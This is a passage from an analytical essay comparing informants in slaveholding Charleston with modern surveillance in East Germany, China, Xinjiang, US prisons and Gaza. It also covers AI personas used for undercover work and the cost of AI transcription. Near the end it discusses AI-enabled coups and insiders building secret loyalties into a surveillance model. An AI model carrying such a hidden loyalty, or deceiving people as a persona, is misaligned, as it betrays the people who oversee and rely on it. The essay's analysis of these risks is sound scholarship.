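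Slaveholders could not fully follow the advice. A government that expects a revolt tonight cannot ignore 40% of its warnings, so it can hide its informants only by raiding people it has no information about. These raids protect the informant but harm the innocent people whose cabins are searched.

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues tested the same idea on workplace harassment in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, using phone surveys at a Bangladeshi garment manufacturer. The surveys asked 2,245 workers about their direct supervisors, according to VoxDev. Some workers answered questions about harassment directly. For others, the survey automatically recorded a random subset of answers as complaints, so a recorded complaint did not prove that a worker had made one. With this second method, reports of physical harassment rose from 1.5% to about 6%, sexual harassment from 1.8% to nearly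 7%, and threats from 9.9% to about 14%.

Researchers can recover the true rate because they know what share of answers the survey altered. If it turns 20% of answers into complaints and 25% of the records are complaints, then about 6% of workers really complained. A manager can use this method to learn whether harassment is a problem, but it doesn't show which complaints are real, so it would not give a governor the names he needs to stop a plot.

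Protecting informants brings in more true reports, but other incentives can produce many worthless ones. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici 2019) models several potential victims who can each report the same abuser. When the punishment is large compared with what the abuser gains from the crime, each person is more likely to report if others do. Reports can then carry almost no information, and one remedy is a lighter punishment. Prisoners in a conspiracy trial differ from the real victims in this model, but Charleston's prisoners also had reason to accuse men whom others were accusing, and conviction could mean death.

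### False alarms

Even an accurate test for plotters produces mostly false positives when plotters are rare. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 people are plotting, and the test correctly flags 99% of plotters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 10 plotters and 100 innocent people, so only about one in eleven suspects would be guilty.

If nobody were plotting, the test would still flag 100 people, so officials could not tell whether a plot existed by counting suspects. Interrogating suspects under threat makes this problem worse. If the authorities threaten all 110 suspects, 10 of whom are plotters, and every plotter and 30% of the innocent confess, about 30 of the 40 confessions are false.

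A second test helps greatly if it is independent of the first. Applied to the 110 suspects, it would again flag nearly all the plotters but only about one of the innocent people. This is why it matters so much that LaRoche and Prioleau apparently reached the Charleston authorities separately. A second test that repeats the first one's mistakes clears none of the innocent suspects, so Charles Drayton's testimony added little to Gell's if he was only repeating it.

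No slaveholding government had a test with known error rates, and the share of people who were plotting varied enormously. In a town where hundreds had joined a plot, most people flagged by the same test could have been guilty. The calculation applies best where few or no people were plotting.

Officials might have accepted many false alarms even if they had understood the odds. If a missed revolt seems 50 times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to act whenever the chance of a real plot is above about 2%. Slaveholders feared for their lives, while a false alarm mainly harmed the people they arrested, and also the treasury if it had to pay an owner for a hanged man.

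## Informants and AI surveillance in use today

Slaveholders could not hear what enslaved people said in private, so they depended on informants to repeat it. Later governments could tap telephones, open letters in bulk and, more recently, sort messages by computer. The governments that listened most closely still recruited informants on a very large scale, which suggests that rulers did not use informants only because they had no other way to listen.

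### East Germany

East Germany is the best-documented case because historians gained access to the files of its secret police, the Ministry for State Security (Stasi), after the state collapsed. By the end of the 1980s, the Stasi had about 91,000 full-time staff and 189,000 informants. The Stasi Records Archive's *The Unofficial Collaborators (IM) of the MfS* calls informants the ministry's "key weapon" and says there was one for about every 90 citizens. Communist Poland had one informant for every 234 people, according to a talk by the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs, summarised in Gedenkbibliothek's *Deutschland einig Spitzelland* (2010).

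The figure of 189,000 counts files, some of which had no informant behind them. BStU's *Bericht über die Erhebungen zur Problematik der IMK und GMS* (2014) examined two doubtful categories. The first was flats and houses that the Stasi used for secret meetings. Researchers traced 872 of these files, and 502 were complete enough to analyse. In 245 of those (49%), the Stasi had obtained the place without recruiting anyone. Officers may have destroyed the more incriminating files in late 1989, so the true share could be lower. The second category was openly loyal citizens who worked with the Stasi. Of the 144 files read from the district of Nordhausen, 13 contained no reports, and another 51 were on people who had reported only on their jobs. BStU advised against dropping either category from the total, but warned that many registered informants of every kind had been inactive for long periods.

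The Stasi built up its informant network after it failed to warn the party leadership of the revolt of 17 June 1953, when workers across East Germany rose against the government. In *Staatssicherheit* (Münkel 2015), a collection of essays on the Stasi, Bernd Florath explains that the state punished dissent, so people hid their opinions and officials could not learn them by asking. The party had thus created what Scott calls a hidden transcript, and to hear it the Stasi needed people who could sit unrecognised at pub tables and family parties.

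Wiretaps were a poor substitute. In the same collection, Arno Polzin estimates that the Stasi could have listened to at most 4,000 domestic calls at once in the late 1980s, far more than its staff could analyse. Each tap also targeted a particular person or number, so officers had to suspect someone before they could listen.

The postal censors monitored more people. About 2,000 of them worked in rooms hidden inside post offices, where they picked out letters by handwriting or the look of the envelope and tried to return them to the post within twelve hours. According to a thesis written inside the Stasi, one reader could get through about 800 letters a day, but Polzin doubts that anyone could have kept that up.

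East Germans expected the authorities to listen. They blamed the Stasi for clicks on the line and late letters, often wrongly. Some called from public telephones or added ironic greetings for whoever was listening in. More staff or better machines would have let the Stasi hear more of these conversations, but people would have been just as careful.

The Stasi's leaders thought their officers relied too much on equipment. In a draft speech to senior staff, the minister, Mielke (1972), complained that officers in a good many open cases planned only technical and organisational measures. He wanted them to find informants who could win the trust of "hostile elements". Under MfS's *Richtlinie 1/76* (1976), a guideline for investigating suspects, officers had to consider first the informants who had supplied the original lead or who already knew the suspects. James Chestnut reasoned similarly in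 Camden in 1816, when he sent Scipio back to the men who had approached him.

According to Florath, just under 4,000 Stasi informants, about 2% of the total, had the task of infiltrating groups that the Stasi considered hostile. They reported on opposition groups for years and also tried to split and paralyse them, which no wiretap could do. Well over 90,000 others kept watch over a particular area, usually their own workplace.

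The people most willing to help the Stasi were often the least useful. More than 33,000 of its helpers supported the government openly, so nobody confided in them. Officers therefore looked for informants who believed in the cause but whose loyalty was less obvious. About half of the informants belonged to the ruling party, compared with 18.5% of adults.

Slaveholders mostly waited for someone to come forward, whereas the Stasi preferred to choose its informants, investigate them and train them. It distrusted people who denounced others on their own initiative, because it could not be sure of their motives, and relied on them less and less over the years. It seldom used blackmail, because it had found that people recruited that way were unreliable.

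These files show that the Stasi still wanted informants even though it could tap phones, plant bugs and open mail, and that the number of informants grew into the 1980s along with the equipment. They do not show how much the Stasi would have missed without informants, since it never tried to manage with technology alone. Its 189,000 informants did not save the government. In the autumn of 1989 huge crowds demonstrated in the streets, and secret reports were of little use against people who now expressed their views openly.

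### Minxin Pei's estimate for China

China has far better technology than the Stasi had, and apparently about as many informants relative to its population. The political scientist Minxin Pei makes this case in his book *The Sentinel State* (2024). In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), he estimates that *xinxiyuan*, or general informants, the most common type, make up 0.7 to 1.1% of the population, or 9.8 to 15.4 million people. Most are unpaid.

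Pei could not get informant numbers from the central government. But most of China's nearly 3,000 county-level jurisdictions publish yearbooks that briefly describe the year's achievements, including those in law enforcement. Pei searched these for sensitive details that had slipped through and estimated a national total from the places that gave figures. He calls the result rough. Counties that publish their number of informants may be the ones proud of having many, which would make the national figure too high. On the other hand, the figure excludes the more specialised informants whom the police recruit themselves.

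The table compares Pei's figures with East Germany's. The numbers of Chinese secret police come from his interview with Kuo, in *'The Sentinel State'*.

| | East Germany, late 1980s | China, Pei's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Secret police | About 91,000, including foreign espionage | About 100,000 in the main domestic bureau |
| Share of the population | 0.6% | Under 0.01% |
| Informants | 189,000 registered | 9.8 to 15.4 million general informants |
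| Share of the population | 1.1% | 0.7 to 1.1% |
| Informants per secret police officer | About 2 | About 100 to 150 |

At the Stasi's ratio, China would need more than eight million secret police. It manages with far fewer partly because local party committees, universities, state companies and neighbourhood committees do much of the watching. The last row therefore compares two differently organised systems and does not mean each Chinese officer handles a hundred informants.

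Most of what Chinese informants report has nothing to do with plots. In *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State* (Cheung 2024), Pei says that only about 3% of the information from general informants counts as "enemy intelligence", such as what a particular dissident is doing. The other 97% concerns the mood and troubles of society. Pei found one useful source on the police's own spies, a police gazette from Shaanxi province. About 10% of these spies infiltrated suspected gangs, dissident groups and underground churches, 40% watched places such as railway stations and libraries, and the rest passed on whatever they heard. In China, as in East Germany, only a small minority of informants seem to have had the kind of access that George Wilson had in Charleston.

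Pei argues that labour and organisation are the "backbone" of Chinese surveillance and that technology supports them. Local officials and informants have to check in person on the whereabouts of people on the government's watch lists. Around politically sensitive dates, the authorities may assign five people to watch a single target. People can hinder facial recognition by wearing a mask and prevent phone tracking by wrapping the phone in foil, but they cannot be sure which of their colleagues is an informant.

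Informants are also cheap. The Communist Party can offer or withhold jobs and other opportunities, so it recruits them through both favours and fear, much as slaveholding governments did. Cameras, by contrast, need constant cleaning and upgrading. Local governments pay about 85% of domestic security costs, and Pei expects them to cut spending on equipment first when money runs short.

Pei's evidence is biased because yearbooks describe what local officials have organised, while the technical details of surveillance are secret. He says scholars know little about how the high-tech part works, so they cannot easily judge how much it contributes. He also gives technology more credit in some statements than in others. He says the Shanghai police can locate a traveller from Beijing as soon as the traveller turns on a phone. In *China's Sentinel State* (Parete 2024), he guesses that officials oversee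 95 to 97% of online activity. He adds that during the pandemic, phone tracking and neighbourhood wardens enforced the lockdowns, while facial recognition was of little use because people were indoors.

These wardens belong to a system called grid management, which divides towns into cells of about 1,000 people. Deng, Demes and Chen, in *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, report that 93% of communities had adopted it by the end of 2016. Grid workers, helped by volunteers, patrol their cells and report through a phone app. In one Beijing district, officials signed up hundreds of delivery couriers, who already went door to door for work.

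An app speeds up reporting but doesn't stop its users from lying. Deng and colleagues found that grassroots officials exaggerate or invent small problems, such as dirty restaurants, to get credit for solving them. They may also hide serious ones, such as protests, to avoid punishment. In 1740, South Carolina's assembly feared similar concealment by slave owners.

In late November 2022, crowds in several Chinese cities protested against the government's pandemic restrictions, many of them holding up blank sheets of paper. The protests surprised the authorities despite their cameras, phone data, informants and grid workers. Pei partly blames the timing, since the protests began on a Saturday, when many officials were off duty and others were waiting for instructions. More importantly, he thinks the system is good at following people already under suspicion but cannot foresee unknown threats.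 Most of the protesters were probably not on either of two watch lists that, by his estimate, together cover between 7.3 and 12.7 million people, slightly under 1% of the population.

The protests are weak evidence about secret plots, because people angry about the same lockdowns could gather with little planning. An informant might have reported the anger without being able to name a date or a leader.

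### Language models in Chinese policing

Pei finished his book before Chinese agencies had much chance to use large language models, AI that can read and write ordinary text. His examples of evasion involve using masks and foil against cameras and phone tracking, which doesn't hide what someone writes in a message.

Much of the newer evidence comes from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank with funding from the Australian and other governments. Its researchers tested Chinese language models and studied procurement documents, company filings and job advertisements. ASPI's *The party's AI* (2025) concludes that the Communist Party uses these models and other AI to automate censorship, improve surveillance and suppress dissent before it spreads. Nathan Attrill, who co-wrote the report, disagrees with Pei about what the system depends on. He says in *China's censorship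 and surveillance were already intense. AI is turbocharging those systems* (2025) that AI has become the "backbone" of control and lets the party watch more people "with less effort".

Tibetan Review's *China developing AI surveillance systems in minority languages* (2025) summarises ASPI's evidence that the Chinese government is developing language models to analyse public opinion in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. Writing in Tibetan used to give people some protection from officials who could read only Chinese. The police had to find Tibetan readers they trusted, but with a working model they would need far fewer. White listeners in Charleston had a similar problem with the plotters' coded talk of "the business", although a model trained on a language does not automatically know a code agreed among a few friends.

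AI is also taking over some surveillance of public places, where a crowd is much easier to detect than the conversation that led to it. According to CNN's story on the report, carried by the local American television station KION, one Shanghai district planned to use AI-powered cameras and drones that could alert the police when a crowd gathered.

Mei (2026), in *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, finds that the Chinese Communist Party increasingly relies on "intelligentization", its term for building AI into security work, and warns that this may create new vulnerabilities. Lopez and Ottinger (2026), in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, discuss a law in force since the summer that forbids parents to teach their children ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. They argue that only AI could supply enough labour to enforce such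 a broad law. That is plausible for schools and the internet. But AI can't monitor what a parent says at home unless a device is listening, so the authorities may still have to learn of the conversation from a child, a relative or a neighbour.

ASPI's sources are better evidence of what agencies buy and what companies promise than of what the systems achieve, because vendors have reason to exaggerate and the police publish few of their failures. To show that AI was replacing informants, researchers would need to count informants again, ideally comparing counties that bought the new systems early with those that bought them late. None of these studies does so. They do weaken Pei's argument about the labour of reading and sorting, which software now does cheaply, but they leave his argument about labour in homes and workplaces largely unaffected.

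### Xinjiang

In Xinjiang, the north-western region where most of China's Uyghurs live, the authorities spent heavily on both technology and labour. *China AI Justice Atlas* lists the region's main data platform, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, among the systems used for predictive policing in China. The platform collects records on people from many sources and flags people for officials to investigate.

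Human Rights Watch obtained the phone app that officials used with the platform and had specialists reverse-engineer it. Its report *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) describes the information the app requested. Machines detected some of the warning signs, such as a phone that had gone offline or a household that used too much electricity. But the app also treated people as suspicious if they did not socialise with their neighbours or often avoided using the front door, which officials could learn only by watching the house themselves or asking next door.

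The government also put observers inside people's homes. According to another Human Rights Watch report, from 2018, the government sent 200,000 officials to live in villages from 2014 onwards, and in December 2017 more than a million officials spent a week staying with families, mainly in the countryside. The visitors asked about religion and politics and reported on their hosts, so Uyghur families who had learned to be careful on the phone were now watched at home too. Families could hardly refuse the visits.

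Police records from the regional capital, Ürümqi, show how software and human surveillance worked together. ASPI's earlier report *The Architecture of Repression* (2021) describes the case of Anayit Abliz, an eighteen-year-old whom the authorities detained for using a file-sharing app, which software could find on his phone. While he was held, neighbourhood officials visited his family six times in one week to check how they were behaving and whether they seemed emotionally stable.

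According to a leaked bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, nearly two-thirds, to "education and training", meaning the internment camps, and arrested 706. The bulletin contains no evidence of how many had planned violence. Real plotters are rare in any population, so most of those flagged were probably false positives.

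Xinjiang is a poor test of the accuracy of surveillance, because a government willing to lock up whole categories of people does not need to know which of them are plotting. The case does suggest that data can increase the demand for human reporting, since each list of suspects gave officials more houses to visit. The evidence comes from an early version of one app, leaked files and interviews with people who had left the region, so it is a much better guide to 2017 than to how the system works today.

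### Prisoners' phone calls and cellmates

Prisons are the closest modern case of a captive population under near-total monitoring. Staff control the rooms, mail and telephones, and prisoners in the United States are warned that their calls may be monitored.

In December 2025 James O'Donnell reported in *MIT Technology Review* that Securus Technologies, which provides phone services to American prisons and jails, had trained a language model on seven years of calls from Texas prisons and was building others for other states and counties. Its president, Kevin Elder, said the software could detect crimes while people were still thinking about them. Securus had spent the previous year testing the software on live conversations but declined to say where. The software flags parts of a conversation, and human staff decide whether to investigate.

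Securus said its monitoring had helped break up trafficking and gang activity run from inside prisons, but it gave no example of a case that only the new AI had uncovered. It also released no error rates, so outsiders cannot tell how many innocent conversations the software flags or how many plans it misses. Prisoners who know about the recording can save sensitive talk for the yard or use a smuggled phone.

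American authorities used informants in jails that already recorded calls. In 2022 the US Department of Justice concluded that the sheriff's and district attorney's offices in Orange County, California, had run informants in the county's jails from 2007 to 2016. The informants drew incriminating statements from prisoners who already had lawyers, which violated the prisoners' constitutional rights. Jailhouse informants were common enough elsewhere that Texas passed a law in 2017 requiring prosecutors to keep records of the informants they used and the benefits they offered. Calls from Texas prisons were later used to train the Securus model.

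The Stasi had done the same with even more control. It kept suspects almost completely isolated in its own remand prisons, which gave them good reason to confide in a cellmate. Its technicians could bug prisons as well as homes, but according to an essay by Roger Engelmann in Münkel's collection, reports from informants in the cells still often played a key part in investigations. Interrogators kept these reports in a separate file, which they did not show even to the public prosecutor.

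But police may keep using an informant because he is convenient, even if he knows nothing. Cellmates can claim that a suspect confessed when no recording shows it, and some invent the confession in return for a lighter sentence, as the Charleston prisoners may have done. The Innocence Project, an American legal organisation, found that jailhouse informants had played a part in nearly one in five of 367 convictions later overturned by DNA evidence. The Orange County evidence also predates language models, and there seems to be no published count of informants in any prison before and after it installed such software.

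### Gaza before October 2023

Israel monitored Gaza with drones, communications intercepts, and a fence fitted with cameras and sensors. On 7 October 2023 thousands of attackers led by Hamas, the armed movement that governed Gaza, broke through the fence at dozens of places, killed about 1,200 people, and took 251 hostages. The official inquiries only partly support the conclusion of many commentators that Israel had relied on surveillance technology and neglected human informants.

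The Israeli military published its main findings in February 2025, and Shin Bet, the domestic security service that runs agents in Gaza, released a summary of its own inquiry a few days later. Both found that Israel had obtained Hamas's plan for a large attack well beforehand. Shin Bet had received versions of it in 2018 and 2022. Officers knew the plan as "Jericho Wall" but treated it as an ambition Hamas could not carry out. The military expected a raid through no more than eight points on the border, while Hamas was preparing about sixty routes.

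Israel had further warnings that night, when Hamas members activated dozens of Israeli SIM cards. In the hours before dawn, senior officers discussed this and other signs and found harmless explanations for them. Shin Bet sent a small team to the border in case of a limited raid. Israel had both the plan and signs that something was happening, but as in Saint-Domingue in 1791, the authorities did too little about a true warning.

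Israel also lacked human sources. Shin Bet's summary listed the difficulty of recruiting and running agents in Gaza among the reasons for the failure. Israel had withdrawn its soldiers and settlers in 2005, so its officers had far fewer chances to meet people there. A well-placed agent could have told them that Hamas's leaders had decided to carry out the intercepted plan and when, which the plan itself could not show.

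Such an agent would have had to be close to the top, because Hamas's leaders told very few people the date and many of the fighters learned of the attack only hours before it began. An informant among those fighters would have had a true report and almost no time left, like Joseph Packwood in Demerara. Israel may also have ignored a warning from an informant. Israel's Channel 12 reported that a source in Gaza told Shin Bet in the summer of 2023 that Hamas was planning something big for the week after Yom Kippur, which fell on 25 September. Officers gave the warning little weight, partly because the source was new.

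The failure owed more to misread intelligence than to a lack of informants. Officers who dismissed a detailed written plan might well have dismissed an agent who confirmed it, although a second, independent source would have been harder to dismiss. Each organisation investigated itself and published only part of its findings, so the inquiries are not neutral evidence. Shin Bet may have found it easier to admit that it had too few agents than that it had misjudged what it already knew.

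### AI personas for undercover work

Some companies now sell police AI infiltrators, which are cheaper than human ones. Overwatch, a product of the New York company Massive Blue, creates AI personas that talk to suspects online and by text message. In April 2025 the news sites 404 Media and *Wired* published Overwatch contracts and a sales presentation they had obtained. The presentation's sample personas included a fourteen-year-old boy, meant to attract child traffickers, and a lonely, divorced woman of thirty-six interested in activism, whom the company labelled a "radicalized" protester.

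Pinal County in Arizona agreed to pay $360,000 for the product, using state money meant for fighting human trafficking. The product had not led to any known arrests there by the summer of 2024. Yuma County, also in Arizona, tried it in 2023 for $10,000 and did not renew the contract, saying it "did not meet our needs". Two customers of one young company are too few to judge the method, and police might keep a successful operation secret until a trial. The models behind such personas have also improved a great deal since 2024.

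Zhang (2026) reports in *How Chinese police infiltrated and monitored the dark web* that Chinese researchers with links to law enforcement collected data from hidden websites and built AI tools to classify sensitive and illegal material. Unlike Overwatch, which is supposed to replace the officer who makes contact, these tools replace the officer who reads through the sites.

An artificial persona starts as a stranger, so it can reach only people who are willing to talk to strangers. William Paul did so when he approached Peter Prioleau on the wharf in Charleston, but Rolla Bennett confided in close friends.

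## Whether AI could do what the enslaved informant did

How far AI could have replaced an informant like Joe LaRoche depends on how much of the work was listening. LaRoche had eaten and worshipped with Rolla Bennett and had once been married to Bennett's wife. No machine could have shared that history, but a microphone under the table could have recorded what Bennett told him over supper.

### The informant's tasks

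Slaveholders most needed informants to overhear private conversations, and a machine can now do this wherever there is a microphone. Anna learned of the Barbados plot of 1675 because she was in the garden when two men talked nearby. A phone could have recorded them, though a person would still have had to put it there, and AI could then have transcribed the conversation and picked it out from thousands of others within minutes.

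Coded words are harder to interpret. A language model could make no more of one mention of "the business" than a white clerk could. But the clerk heard only one conversation. By comparing months of them, a model might show that a harness maker, a coachman and the governor's servant kept discussing some business, although they had none in common. If two friends agreed on a new phrase where no microphone could hear them, the model could only guess at its meaning, whereas LaRoche could ask Bennett what he meant.

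AI personas can chat with strangers for months, and some users grow attached to them. AI can also exploit someone's trust in a friend by imitating the friend's voice or writing style, though this works only at a distance and may fail when the real friends next meet. Winning trust face to face still takes a person. The Camden plotters approached Scipio because they already knew him, and he could then go back and sit among them.

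Human informants were poor judges of who was serious. LaRoche and George Wilson both repeated the claim that 4,000 men would come from James Island. Software can compare what a man says with where he goes and what he buys, so it could show that nobody had acquired a horse or a gun. It is much harder to train a model to tell a plotter from an angry talker, because there are few real plots to train it on and governments seldom find out which suspects were innocent.

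Machines might have replaced Royal as a guide to the runaways' camp in the Santee swamps. Drones with heat-sensing cameras would now have a good chance of finding a camp with cooking fires, and police can often trace someone who carries a phone. A forged message could replace him as a decoy if the fugitives had phones, but otherwise the authorities would still need someone the group recognised.

In court, a recording is better evidence than a frightened prisoner's memory. It would have shown, for example, whether Charles Drayton was only repeating Monday Gell. But AI can fabricate speech, so a court that cares about the truth needs a person to explain how the authorities obtained the recording and who has handled it since.

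Informants also spread distrust, which the Charleston court openly valued. Microphones do this less well than an informer, who makes people doubt their friends, because people who know about a microphone can walk away from it and still trust one another. AI could come closer to the informer's effect by forging messages that make a loyal member of a group look like a traitor. The Stasi had to split groups person by person, but a model could write to thousands of people in a day.

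### Microphones in Charleston, 1822

Suppose that Charleston had made every enslaved person wear a microphone from January 1822, and that an AI model from late 2026 had read the transcripts. The table is based on the assumptions that the witnesses told the truth and that nobody yet knew how well the system worked.

| Conversation | Approximate date | What the microphones would have recorded | When the authorities actually heard of it |
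|---|---|---|---|
| Drayton tries to recruit Patrick | Early 1822 | An invitation, and a refusal that mentions death | During the trials |
| Bennett tells LaRoche the plan | March | A planned rising and, at some point, its targets | 14 June |
| Men discuss the news with Gell | Over several months | Newspaper stories, complaints, talk of emancipation | Mostly in July |
| William Paul approaches Peter Prioleau | 25 May | An open invitation and a reference to a list of names | 30 May |
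| Bennett talks to Wilson | June | Hints, pleading and weeping | 14 June |

With a recording, officials would have had about three months' warning of Bennett's plan instead of two days. LaRoche kept the secret all spring, and they would not have had to wait for Wilson to persuade him to talk. They would also have heard about Paul five days sooner.

By itself, a transcript of Bennett's conversation with Wilson might show only that one friend had begged another to give something up. A model that had already processed transcripts of Bennett's suppers with LaRoche could have connected them to this conversation.

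Transcribing the talk in Gell's shop would have caused the most trouble. Complete transcripts would have done much to settle whether Johnson is right that the men there were only talking, but they would also have contained rebellious remarks by many people who never planned anything. A court could have used them to acquit men if it was honest, or to hang more if it was frightened.

Denmark Vesey was free, so if the law had required only slaves to wear microphones, they would have picked up his words only when an enslaved person was nearby. Charleston would probably have made free Black people wear them too. The federal census of 1820 counted 1,475 free Black people in the city and 12,652 slaves.

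White people would have had their own objections. Bennett worked in the governor's house, so his microphone would have recorded the governor. Planters who resented a patrol in their slave quarters would also have resented transcripts of their own dinner conversations. They might have demanded an exemption for house servants, even though house servants gave some of the most valuable warnings in the Caribbean.

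After the first arrests, plotters would have stopped speaking so openly. Some already knew how to muffle a conversation with quilts or hide a meaning in a hymn. They could have talked beside a blacksmith's anvil, written in the dirt or used hand signs. Someone could have left his microphone in a cabin where a friend kept talking. Officials could have responded by investigating silences, such as when two microphones went quiet in the same place, much as Xinjiang's police platform flagged phones that had gone offline. But people sleep, pray and work in noisy shops, so most silences would have been innocent.

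Adapting would have made it much harder for the plotters to recruit. Bennett and LaRoche could have built a private code from years of shared memories. Paul had no such history with Prioleau, a near-stranger on the wharf, and could not have recruited him without speaking plainly. A plot that could grow only among people who already understood each other would have stayed small, more like Nat Turner's than Gabriel's. Fewer people could have betrayed it, but it would not have had enough people to win.

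### What the listening would cost

*Are Women Really More Talkative Than Men?* (Matthias Mehl and colleagues, 2007) recorded American and Mexican students and estimated that they spoke about 16,000 words a day. If Charleston's 12,650 enslaved people talked as much, they spoke about 200 million words a day, or about 22,500 hours of speech at 150 words a minute. That is roughly 270 million tokens, the word fragments by which AI companies charge.

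Prices vary between companies and change quickly. The table uses round figures in line with list prices from 2025 and early 2026, and a careful buyer would probably pay closer to the lower end now.

| Daily work | Low price | Cost per day | High price | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing 22,500 hours | 4 cents an hour | $900 | 36 cents an hour | $8,100 |
| Reading 270 million tokens | 10 cents per million | $27 | $5 per million | $1,350 |
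| Total | | About $930 | | About $9,450 |

That comes to between 7 and 75 cents per person per day, or between $340,000 and $3.4 million a year for the city. With the cheaper model, reading the transcripts costs almost nothing compared with transcribing the audio. People reading 250 words a minute would need about 13,500 hours to read each day's transcripts. Charleston would have needed nearly 1,700 full-time readers, about one for every six white residents, including children.

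The estimate leaves out the microphones, the network and the people who would investigate what the model flagged. It also assumes that the model processes each day's talk once, but the model would have to process some of the material again to connect a remark in June with one in March. Many people in and around Charleston spoke Gullah, a creole of English and African languages. Transcription software has been trained on few recordings of Gullah, so errors would have been common at first.

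Monitoring a whole country would still be expensive at list prices. At 7 cents per person a day, 1.4 billion people would cost over $35 billion a year, although a government with its own computers could pay much less and could start with the people it most distrusted. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on AI and authoritarian rule, describes a "dramatic reduction" in the cost and labour of surveillance, and the Charleston figures support this for the labour of reading.

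### The case that rulers will no longer need informants

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), makes the broadest argument. People who seize power have always needed others to cooperate, including soldiers to obey orders and officials to keep the state running. Those people can refuse, which limits what a small group can do. If AI could do their jobs, the group would no longer need their consent. The paper is mainly about how someone might take over a government, but the argument extends easily to informants. The authorities also needed LaRoche's cooperation, and he withheld it for three months.

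Dario Amodei applies similar reasoning to surveillance in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, writes that autocracies now depend on humans to carry out their orders, and that humans often have limits to how inhumane they will be. He argues that a sufficiently powerful AI could probably break into any computer system and make sense of all the world's electronic communications. It could do the same for in-person conversations if a government built recording devices or took over existing ones. It might list everyone who disagreed with the government, even if their disagreement "isn't explicit in anything they say or do".

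If Amodei is right about that last step, careful speech would no longer protect anyone. Bennett could have said nothing dangerous and still given himself away by whom he visited and when. But Amodei is predicting what stronger systems could do, and he cites no test in which a model found hidden disloyalty. His account of reading and sorting ordinary talk does not depend on that prediction.

He adds that existing law may not prevent it. He thinks the American government could probably record all conversations in public places without violating the Constitution, though until recently nobody could have sorted through so much speech. In a separate statement about Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) points out that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing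 and associations without a warrant. AI can combine these scattered records into a picture of someone's life, so a ruler who can buy them does not have to make anyone wear a microphone.

AI would also be more likely than human informants to expose a plot, especially one among a few people who trust each other. Informants were already likely to expose a plot of several hundred people, but they were useless against Nat Turner's four trusted friends, because none of the four was willing to tell. A system that caught half of all recruiting conversations would have missed all four of Turner's only about 6% of the time, unless one good code hid them all.

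Well before language models existed, the economist Bryan Caplan wrote about how long a totalitarian government could last. Bet On It's *What the Future Holds* reprints parts of his chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He observes that the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China loosened its controls after Mao. Caplan concludes that succession is the key to a regime's survival. While free countries exist, a totalitarian state has to expose its future leaders to foreign influences or fall behind, and some of those leaders stop believing in the system. He thinks the great technological danger is anything that solves this succession problem.

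*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an overview by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, draws on Caplan and lists surveillance, behavioural engineering and longer-lived leaders as possible ways to keep a totalitarian regime stable. AI that monitored officials' private conversations could identify a future reformer before anyone promoted him. It could also watch the secret police, so the ruler would not need informants within it.

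Quoting his own chapter on Econlib in 2008, Caplan gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and last for a thousand more. He called the figure a guess, and he made it long before current AI. His argument also fits a dictatorship better than a slave society. South Carolina's planters had no single ruler to replace, and most of their children grew up believing in slavery, so their system survived many successions without AI.

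### The case that they still will

People who fear surveillance adapt to it, and those with the most to hide adapt first. They leave their phones at home, meet outdoors and say nothing important to anyone they have not known for years. By the time a government has good microphones everywhere, it may be recording little more than what people are willing to say in front of the powerful, which Scott calls the public transcript.

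Some of that transcript would be false. Video of Prince Klaas's dance in Antigua, or audio of the polite answers Elias Horry's coachman gave for years, would not have been much use without someone who knew what the dance or the answers meant.

In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang argues that repression leads people to censor themselves, which leaves less useful information in the data censors use to train their AI. Using data on Chinese censorship, he found that the AI was less accurate where there had been more censorship and repression beforehand. Its performance fell further in a crisis, when people began to say what they really thought. Adding more data did not easily fix the problem.

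Yang's result suggests that a government would struggle to compile Amodei's list of secret opponents, because it cannot easily train a model to recognise disloyalty that nobody has revealed. The result applies less to a general language model, which has already learned from the writing of people in freer countries. Yang himself found that material from the free world could help the censors.

People can also overload such a system with false alarms. If each of Charleston's 12,650 enslaved people had joked about a rising once a month, the system would have flagged more than 400 extra remarks a day, on top of its ordinary false alarms. But officials could have punished the jokers, so few people would have wanted to start. If officials had instead told the model to ignore jokes, plotters could have disguised their plans as jokes.

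Finally, somebody has to explain what a recording means. Officials who had heard a recording of Bennett's suppers with LaRoche would have wanted to know whether the plan was still going ahead and whom Bennett really trusted. They could have arrested him and asked, but he might have given the kind of confession that Charleston's prisoners gave. Or they could have persuaded LaRoche to go back for another meal, as James Chestnut did with Scipio.

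These objections are strong for a handful of close friends but much weaker for a revolt, because avoiding microphones makes recruiting slow and dangerous. Microphones also get harder to avoid as people need phones to work, travel and pay for things. An enslaved person in the imagined Charleston could not have put the microphone down for an evening without giving officials a reason to investigate.

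### Depending on those who build and run the system

Charleston would have had to rely on somebody to make, fit and maintain the microphones. Enslaved craftsmen did much of the city's skilled work. The court accused one of them, the blacksmith Tom Russell, of making pikes for the plot, and the city might have hired a man like him to repair the clasps. A modern government has the same problem with engineers, suppliers and the models themselves. It may need fewer people than before, but each of them can do more damage.

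Davidson and his co-authors worry that a few insiders could build secret loyalties into an AI system that appears to serve someone else. An engineer could use this method to make a surveillance model overlook his friends. Slaveholders who lost one informant could still hear from another, whereas a thousand copies of one model would all have the same blind spot.

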